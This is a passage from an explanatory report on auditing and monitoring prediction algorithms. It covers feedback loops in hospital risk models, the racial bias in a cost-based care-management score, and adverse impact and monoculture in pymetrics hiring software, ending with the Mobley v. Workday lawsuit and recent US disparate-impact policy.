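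The paper proves that such cases exist in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no characteristic. It also proves a result about calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for every type of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference. Unchanged calibration therefore doesn't show a monitoring team that a model is good, because the model may be doing nothing for patients.

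Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital denies a form of life support to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure, so they don't receive the treatment, and they die. The retrained model predicts 0% survival for this group, even if the treatment has improved.

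### Evidence from models in use

Vaid and colleagues found the problem by simulation, before any hospital had reported losing accuracy in this way. The closest real case is a Scottish risk score for emergency hospital admission. General practitioners have been able to see version 3 since about 2012 and may give extra care to patients with high scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues built version 4 from records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when version 3 was already in use (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). If version 3 had prompted care that kept people out of hospital, version 4 would underestimate their risk, and replacing version 3 could take that care away.

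The researchers could not measure this effect, because Scotland had no comparable patients whose doctors lacked access to the score. They proposed showing doctors whichever of the two scores was higher. This protects patients whose risk version 4 underestimates, but makes the scores slightly less accurate overall.

The systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that many models in clinical use have no plan for updating, so the simulation's first scenario may be uncommon. Leaving a model alone can be reasonable for a while, since Liley and colleagues found no loss of performance over three years in a test model that they never retrained.

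Retraining can also help. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a long-term study of kidney injury prediction in which updating improved performance. Retraining also helped the Australian admissions model and the calculator for nausea after surgery described in the previous section, but researchers tested both on past records, and no clinician had acted on the predictions. Retraining is safest when the model has had little influence on outcomes, and so has done little to help patients.

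### Remedies and their costs

Vaid and colleagues' strongest recommendation is to record when clinicians act on a prediction. They acknowledge that a hospital without such records would have to stop using its models until it could collect them. Balcarcel and colleagues make a similar recommendation, because a model that appears to be failing may be working well if staff usually follow its advice.

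Even with good records, developers must decide how to handle the affected patients when they retrain a model. Excluding them removes the patients the model most needs to learn from. In the 1,000-patient example, excluding everyone flagged would leave a group with a 2.5% injury rate. Developers can instead add a variable showing which patients had a prediction acted on, but the simulated models relied too heavily on that information and did worse on later patients. Neither method fully restored performance.

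A more direct method is to withhold predictions from a small random group, called a holdout set. Its members receive ordinary care, so their outcomes can be used to measure risk without the model's influence. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate this with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set would not get a score, so some who needed aspirin would not receive it.

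The hospital can estimate how many patients would be harmed by withholding some of the kidney model's predictions. To tell whether the model's positive predictive value is actually 40% or 20%, with the same error risks as in the housing office example, the hospital needs to withhold warnings for about 33 flagged patients. If it withholds 5% of predictions, this takes about 3,300 admissions. If the value is still 40% and extra care prevents half of the injuries, about seven of the 33 patients will suffer an injury that a warning would have prevented.

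Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that avoiding this cost can be less ethical than accepting it, because everyone would then get inaccurate scores. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total cost need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size. A population 1,000 times larger would bear about 100 times the total cost, or a tenth as much per person.

Some hospitals may prefer to randomize whole wards or teams. Such a trial measures whether patients do better when staff have the model, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best test of a model's safety. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

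Statistical adjustment withholds nothing. Feng and colleagues apply it to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, where a high risk may prompt a follow-up appointment. The method, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to the kinds of patient who rarely go without the extra care:

estimated events without extra care = sum of 1/p over untreated patients who had the event

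Here p is a patient's probability of going untreated. Suppose doctors in the kidney example leave one in five of the 200 flagged patients without extra care. Of those 40 patients, 16 develop an injury, and each counts as five. The estimate is 80 injuries, which is correct.

The calculation fails if doctors choose not to treat patients who look healthier in ways the records don't capture. If the 40 untreated patients had a true risk of 20%, they would have only eight injuries, and the estimate would be 40 injuries. A sound model would then appear to have lost half its positive predictive value. The method also requires that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated, which becomes less likely as doctors trust the model more.

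Feng and colleagues compared monitoring methods in simulations where clinicians closely followed the model. A chart that made no adjustment was the fastest to detect a deterioration that affected everyone, partly because successful care had already lowered the measured positive predictive value, but it could be among the slowest in other cases. Randomizing treatment sped up detection only when the deterioration affected patients who received follow-up, because it provided more of those patients to study. The method that performed best overall tested for overconfident predictions. It worked about as well without randomization, but it assumed that the records captured everything relevant to the choice of treatment.

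A simpler option is to monitor only untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* shows that this can work if any difference between treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk stays constant over time. But if the model deteriorates mainly for high-risk patients and doctors treat nearly all of them, monitoring will be slow to detect the problem because too few of these patients are left untreated.

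### Faults between two owners

These remedies are harder to apply when one model distorts another's data. Suppose the kidney model and the death model each have an owner. The kidney model's owner sees fewer injuries and has no reason to examine predictions of death. The death model's owner sees too many false alarms, but finds that the software is unchanged and the death records are accurate. The explanation is in the kidney model's alerts, which the death model's owner may not be able to see. Switching off the death model would not remove the distortion, and switching off the kidney model would bring back the injuries.

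Adding models makes the cause harder to trace. Death can follow kidney injury, sepsis or pneumonia, so separate warning systems for these conditions would all change the same death records. Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals simulate their updating plans before installing a model and reissue all of a patient's predictions after any change in treatment. They note that continuously collecting the necessary data is expensive. Feng and colleagues list interactions between algorithms among the problems that still need research.

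In a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2023), Vaid said the findings apply equally outside health care. The simulations did not test this, but the mechanism does not depend on medicine. For example, if one model leads a bank to block a payment before anyone can confirm the fraud, a second model trained on confirmed frauds will lack that case.

Finding such a fault would require a record of every prediction that influenced each patient's care, across all the models in use. Keeping that record requires a list of the models and someone responsible for the whole list. Vaid and colleagues describe the usual practice as "fire-and-forget" deployment, often by the vendors of electronic record systems. A hospital that starts keeping such a record now still can't tell which of its older outcomes a model has changed, and those outcomes can still be used to train the next model.

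## A health programme that used cost to measure need

A CUSUM chart compares a model's predictions with the outcome its developers chose to predict, so it cannot show that they chose the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that mistake in a commercial score that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

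The extra care consists of dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments for people with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients with the greatest need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and primary care doctors considered whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th. A doctor considering one of these patients had no reason to doubt the score, and couldn't tell from it how ill other patients with the same score were.

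The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, including scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Extra care that improved patients' health could have distorted this comparison, as it did in the simulated hospital models, but the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect.

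To estimate how many Black patients had missed out, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score would probably select a smaller share of Black patients, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the score was supposed to predict. The simulation also never replaced a healthier Black patient with a sicker white patient.

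### Right about cost, wrong about need

The score predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost.

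Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The model had no information about race, but it could use past costs to predict that some patients would keep costing less than expected for their illnesses.

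In the invented example below, insurers spend $5,000 per illness on patients in group A and $4,000 on patients in group B. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000.

| Illnesses | Group A: predicted cost | Group A: actual cost | Group B: predicted cost | Group B: actual cost | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Neither |
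| 4 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | Group A only |
| 5 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Both |

Even though every cost prediction is exactly right, a patient in group B must have five illnesses to get into the programme, while a patient in group A needs only four.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The next table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

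| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7% (last row). That figure is a better guide to what a new target could achieve in practice than the simulated 46.5%.

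### Calibration by group

A score is calibrated by group if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. For an outcome Y, a score R and groups A and B, the condition is:

E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B]

E stands for the average. To check the condition, an analyst sorts patients into bands by score and compares the two groups' average outcomes within each band. The hospital's score nearly passed when Y was cost but failed when Y was chronic conditions. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

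A dashboard that tracked cost would therefore have shown no serious fault, even with separate figures for each race. A chart designed to detect decline would probably have raised no alarm either, because there is no evidence that the score had ever measured need correctly. An organization can catch this kind of fault only if it monitors at least one outcome that is independent of the model's target.

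Comparing selection rates, often the first step in legal tests of disparate impact, would have wrongly made the score appear to favour Black patients. The study's figures imply that about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients scored above the 97th percentile. The disadvantage to Black patients appears only after allowing for need, because they had 1.9 active conditions on average and white patients had 1.2.

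An organization also has to decide which kind of fairness it wants. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clinical risk models, notes that equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration within groups are incompatible under realistic conditions, and leaves the choice to the institution that uses the model. For a programme meant for the sickest patients, calibration on need fits best.

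One year of data would have been enough for the hospital to detect the gap. In an average year, about 177 Black and 823 white patients in the sample scored above the 97th percentile. Even if the number of conditions had a standard deviation of three, a difference of one condition between the groups' averages would equal about four standard errors, far more than chance is likely to produce. The hospital held the scores, the diagnoses and the patients' reported race, and the vendor later reproduced the result on its own national data. Either could have made the comparison, but academic researchers did it instead, and their paper appeared almost four years after the period it covered.

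### Choosing the independent outcome

*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision software before use, sets three conditions for a measure of need. The measure must not depend on the model's target or on the data behind that target. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of care used. It must come from outside the model's input data. If no available measure meets all three, *RISED* treats the comparison as informative only.

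The count of chronic conditions only partly meets them. Diagnoses were among the score's inputs, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. If Black patients had less access to care, the count would understate their illnesses, and the true gap would be larger than one condition.

Laboratory tests avoid some of this problem but have drawbacks. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared two models that chose a tenth of participants to test for undiagnosed diabetes, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on blood results. Among non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, the first model selected 32% and the second 89%. But the second model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26% for the first, and only about 3% of those it selected had the disease. The paper also cautions that HbA1c, a blood measure of average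 sugar levels, may be higher in Black and South Asian people than in others with the same blood sugar. Obermeyer and colleagues also used HbA1c, so this difference may explain part of the diabetes gap they found.

Official records capture almost every death, whether or not the person had been seeing a doctor. In *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025) used deaths to examine a formula that predicts spending from age, sex and diagnoses. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, uses the formula to adjust its payments to private insurers. Among 4.2 million people, the formula predicted slightly too much spending for rural residents. The researchers then built a second model that used the same inputs to predict deaths. There were 17% more rural deaths than it predicted,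 and 4% fewer urban ones. Because this model predicted deaths rather than spending, its error is more likely to come from missing rural diagnoses. Deaths are an imperfect measure of need because they don't capture pain or disability and may reflect poor care as well as poor health.

Averages for a whole group can also hide errors. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) examined artificial data based on the hospital's records and found that errors for different kinds of patient offset one another.

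### Missing records of race and disability

Checking calibration by group requires a record of each person's group. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as white if they had not reported another race or ethnicity, so this group may include some who reported nothing. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) studied 4.4 million Medicare members using race codes that an algorithm had partly estimated. Race remained unknown for 83,649 members. They were younger than the whole sample (69 on average, compared with 75) and more likely to be men (65%, compared with 44%), so excluding them would not remove people at random.

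Where records are missing, analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses. US census tables show the racial make-up of common surnames and of small areas, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 5 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 5 in 6 chance of being Black. The method assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated within each racial group.

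Random errors in such estimates shrink the measured gap. In the invented example, patients with the same score had an average of four illnesses in group A and five in group B. If 95% of the people labelled A and 70% of those labelled B actually belong to those groups, the measured averages are 4.05 and 4.7, and about a third of the gap disappears. Other errors can exaggerate the gap. The method is most likely to mislabel Black patients who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If those patients also have better access to care than other Black patients, the patients it correctly labels as Black will have more unmet need than Black patients in general.

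A sample with accurate records may be enough to find a distorted target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for doing this on the same problem, in which cost was used to measure need. It used 1,024 records, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. A hospital could ask that many patients about their health directly, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

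Disability is hard to infer from names and addresses. Medicare records whether a person first qualified because of a disability, but this marker misses someone who became disabled at 70. Of the members Reitsma and colleagues studied, 7.6% had first qualified through disability.

The law may also restrict collection. European data protection law allows organizations to process data on race and health only on limited grounds. The EU's AI Act lets vendors of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, except for home loans, where most must. The US consumer finance regulator has therefore used surnames and addresses to look for discrimination in car loans.

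### What changed afterwards

The vendor was Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. After the researchers contacted it, Optum repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with Optum, unpaid, and hoped to include the improvement in a later version.

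Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quotes UnitedHealth's statement that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The statement was true, and the study had already reported that the model predicted cost well.

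The company also argued that hospitals should combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported. At the hospital in the study, doctors' knowledge made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance, while choosing those predicted to have the most illness would have produced 26.9%. An analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare asked whether the fault was in the tool or in its use. Optum had sold a prediction of cost and the hospital had used it as a measure of need, so each could hold the other responsible for the mismatch.

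On 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, two New York State departments told UnitedHealth to show that the score was not discriminatory or stop using it. HSF Kramer's *NY DFS Issues Industry Letter on Health Outcomes and Disparities* (2022) describes how one of them ordered health insurers in November 2022 to answer questions about how they measured disparities. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that Congress asked a federal health agency in 2020 to review the use of race in medical algorithms. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own Medicare models against the study's definition and reported no racial bias.

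Health programmes for members of Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, still typically select patients by predicted cost or hospital use, according to Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*. The researchers tested ranking patients by predicted benefit instead. Over four months, clinics that adopted the new ranking had about 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than clinics that kept the old one. The clinics were not assigned at random, and several of the researchers worked for the company that provided the care.

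Medicare's formula also still predicts spending. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2026), in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data*, re-estimated it on records from private plans, again with resource use as the outcome. A spending target does not always lead to underpayment. Reitsma and colleagues found that a close approximation of the formula predicted $691 more per Black member than Medicare spent. They calculated that raising the prediction by another $518 would reflect what Black members would cost if they had the same access to care as white members, and they could make this change with almost no loss of accuracy. An insurer would not have to provide more care in return for either amount.

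Predicting spending more accurately can widen the gap between payment and need. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that explained 44% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15% for Medicare's formula. The model placed 15.8% of Black members and 22.9% of Hispanic members in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under Medicare's formula. The model's figures almost exactly matched actual spending. If these members receive less care than equally ill white members, Medicare would pay insurers less for many of them as its predictions improved.

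## One vendor's screening software across many employers

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the cost score using one hospital's records. One employer's records can't reveal every fault in hiring software, because some harm is visible only when the same applicant's results are compared across companies. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for such harm in 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, which a single vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

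Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives every applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, about 42% of applications don't get a recommendation. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a recruiter would see each negative result among about a thousand others, and the applicant would get an ordinary rejection. The researchers did not have the employers' final decisions, but they count "do not recommend" as a rejection because no one could read that many applications by hand.

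### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, and three other federal agencies adopted guidelines in 1978 for comparing groups of applicants. The comparison starts with the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who pass:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

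Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is large enough to matter. The gap must also be too large to put down to chance, which Bommasani and colleagues check with a z-test:

z = difference in selection rates / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant at the 5% level.

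Suppose 300 white and 200 Black people apply for a job, and the software recommends 180 of the white applicants (60%) and 90 of the Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The software recommended 270 of all 500 applicants, so p is 0.54 and z is 0.15 / √[0.54 × 0.46 × (1/300 + 1/200)] = 3.3. The position meets both conditions and so shows adverse impact, the term in US employment practice for disparate impact. This is a signal of possible illegality but doesn't prove it, because an employer can defend a selection procedure as related to the job.

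Bommasani and colleagues applied the two tests to each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) showed adverse impact, and those 47 received 14.74% of all applications from Asian people. If the software had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group for these positions, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. The counts include a correction for running hundreds of tests, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Without it, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants.

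The vendor had already looked for such disparities. It tries to remove bias from each model before use, and in 2023 its researchers published an analysis that reported only results pooled across all positions. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, well above the level that would prompt scrutiny.

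The new results also have weaknesses. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the affected positions. They also applied a US standard to a worldwide applicant pool whose most common city was London. They had no measure of how well the games predict job performance, so they can't say whether an employer could justify the disparities.

### Why a position with 40 applicants rarely settles anything

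Suppose the same software, with the same underlying rates of 60% and 45%, screens 20 white and 20 Black applicants for a smaller job. The most likely result is 12 and 9 recommendations, which gives a z of 0.95. With 12 white applicants recommended, the gap would be significant only if five or fewer Black applicants were recommended, an impact ratio of 0.42 or lower. The test would detect the software's disparity about one time in seven. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the test would need about 173 applicants from each group.

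Dropping the significance test would not help. If the software recommended 58% of both groups, the ratio for Black applicants would fall below 0.8 by chance at about one in five positions of this size.

Applicant pools for real positions are usually less balanced. Only about 9% of the pymetrics applicants who reported a race were Black, so 40 of them would typically include four Black and 14 white people. If the software recommended eight of the white applicants, the test could detect adverse impact only if the software rejected all four Black applicants. The share of positions found to show adverse impact, 10.6%, therefore depends partly on which positions were large enough to test.

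Pooling helps here, as it did with the veterans' score: ten positions with 20 applicants from each group and the same gap give a z of 3.0. But it can hide a disparity when groups apply to different jobs, as in this invented example:

| Job | Group A: recommended | Group B: recommended | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
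| Both jobs pooled | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

The software recommends group B at a lower rate for each job but at a higher rate in the pooled figures, because most of the group's members apply for the job that is easier to get. Pooling can also create a disparity. If the software recommended 80% of warehouse applicants and 40% of analyst applicants from each group, the pooled rates would be 48% for group A and 72% for group B, a ratio of 0.67.

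A safer method compares the groups within each position and then adds up the differences. At each of the ten small positions, 21 of 40 applicants pass, so Black applicants would get 10.5 recommendations under equal treatment, but they get nine. Over ten positions they are 15 short, or about three standard deviations. This method would also expose the disadvantage in the table. It fails when disparities run in opposite directions and cancel out, as in Bommasani and colleagues' example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, so an auditor also has to check the larger positions one by one. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance lets vendors supply data from several employers, and its sample calculation appears to pool all the data.

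### Rejected at every position

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Its critics worry that a person rejected by one employer will be rejected everywhere. In the pymetrics data, 522 people applied to exactly ten positions each, and about 21 of those people (4%) were not recommended for any of them.

To judge whether 4% is high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen if each position decided independently. For one applicant, the chance of failing everywhere is then the product of the rejection rates at the positions they applied to:

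chance rate = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s₁₀)

Each s is a position's selection rate. The researchers plot the average chance rate for these applicants but don't state the number. If every position rejected the average 41.8%, the chance rate would be 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.02%, which is less than one person in 522. In a separate simulation, described below, the researchers' chance rate also fell below 0.1% at ten models. The 4% is imprecise because it represents only about 21 people, but the pattern holds in larger groups. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all of them, compared with about 3% expected by chance at the average rejection rate.

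This is partly because applicants don't start over with each employer. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for any application within 330 days. Forty-two models also served more than one company, so some applicants got the same score twice.

The excess over chance does not by itself show that the shared vendor is at fault. Competent recruiters working separately would also tend to agree about a weak candidate. If a tenth of applicants each had a 90% chance of rejection at any given position, independent decisions would still leave 3.5% of all applicants rejected by all ten positions.

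Bommasani and colleagues try to rule this out using an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the chance rate, and Bommasani's team suggests that the excess may be specific to centralized algorithmic screening. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists had made the résumés equally appealing, so employers had no strong and weak candidates to agree about. A better comparison would follow real applicants through several vendors' software.

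The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 applicants. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every kind of job, so the researchers then ran a simulation using only models linked, through shared applicants, to the jobs each person had applied for. In this simulation, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' results had been independent.

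### Who could have seen the pattern

An employer can compare groups among applicants for its own positions if it has collected their race, but it can't tell that an applicant it rejects has also been rejected by nine other companies. The applicant knows about all ten rejections but usually doesn't know which software was involved, and even a long run of rejections proves little. If each employer independently rejected 97% of its applicants, about one in 20 people who applied to 100 jobs would be rejected every time.

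The vendor, pymetrics, could see each applicant's results across all its clients because it gave each applicant a single identifier. A regulator would need new data to do this. The EEOC collects annual workforce figures from companies with at least 100 employees, but these are anonymous totals that can't be linked from one employer to another. People rejected everywhere may also have no protected characteristic in common, in which case the EEOC would have no reason under discrimination law to investigate.

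Researchers found the pattern because pymetrics chose to give them the data. Their agreement let the company review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block publication. They presented the results in June 2026, seven and a half years after the first decision and three and a half years after the last. They warn that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider requiring access to such data.

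### The case for shared algorithms

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. Raghavan had earlier helped show that two firms can make worse hires by sharing an algorithm, even one more accurate than their own.

Their main argument is that, with a fixed number of jobs, sharing an algorithm changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. Suppose two firms with one job each choose among three candidates. If both use the ranking A, B, C, the first firm hires A, the second hires B, and C is left without a job. If the firms use different rankings, one person is still left without a job. It may even be someone both firms rank second, as B is when one firm's ranking is A, B, C and the other's is C, B, A.

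Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a first screening has much value for someone who doesn't get the job. On fairness, they reply that candidates differ in merit and so need not have equal chances. They don't accept that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. A shared algorithm will shut out a group if it ranks that group last, but separate algorithms can do so in many other ways.

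The hiring data can't refute the counting argument, because they end before anyone is hired. They do show that pymetrics's software, unlike the model, applied a fixed cut-off instead of ranking people for a set number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people succeed somewhere when separate algorithms apply a fixed threshold. With separate algorithms, more people would therefore have reached a human recruiter, though perhaps no more would have been hired. The 4% measures how unevenly the vendor's software distributed the chance to reach a recruiter.

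The data favour the critics on another point, the fear of permanent exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and they call a system that scores people once and forwards the result to every firm a caricature. Yet pymetrics came close to such a system for 330 days at a time. Each position's model could weigh an applicant's results differently, but the applicant could not change them during that period.

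They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The study partly supports this, since one dataset covered 156 employers. But the vendor had the same data and missed the disparities because it pooled the employers together.

The objection they find most compelling is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, and it always picks the candidates who look best, no employer learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. Employers using different algorithms make different choices and may discover good candidates by accident. Because pymetrics trains its models on people a client already employs, a kind of worker the client has never hired can't appear among the examples of success.

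### Mobley v. Workday

The main US test of who is responsible for shared hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday. More than 11,500 organizations use the company's human resources software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability after more than 100 rejections through its platform. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, but Workday says the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' products.

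No court has decided whether the software discriminates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as an "agent" of employers who had delegated screening to it. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) then allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the period. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. She also held that differences between employers did not defeat the claim at this stage if statistics could prove that one common system had a net effect. That approach favours pooling results across employers, which would have missed most of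 what Bommasani and colleagues found.

The plaintiffs have had difficulty getting the statistics. Workday hosts the applicants' data, but its contracts bar it from looking at the data except under a court order. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that this exception did not give Workday legal control of the data, so the plaintiffs could not demand it from Workday. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. In the same ruling, the judge let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected that data in order to give legal advice. The plaintiffs also caused delays. Three months after receiving Workday's customer list, they had not subpoenaed any third parties, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring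 Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

Lin has since ruled that federal age discrimination law does cover disparate impact on job applicants (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June 2026 she also let claims under California law and federal disability law proceed. The disability claim concerns "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday responded that its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

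More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent wider classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, since people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected, whatever software the employer used. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

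### US policy since April 2025

While the case has moved forward, the federal government has been withdrawing from enforcing the law that the case relies on. In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump told the EEOC to remove disparate impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC's enforcement plan now prioritizes intentional discrimination, and its guidance on adverse impact in hiring software is no longer on its website.

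On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, went further. In response to a question from the EEOC's chair, it concluded that the disparate impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The conclusion also covers the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Mondaq reports that under the opinion's proposed standard, a selection procedure counts as job-related unless it is irrational or arbitrary. A game-based test trained on data from successful employees would probably meet that standard.

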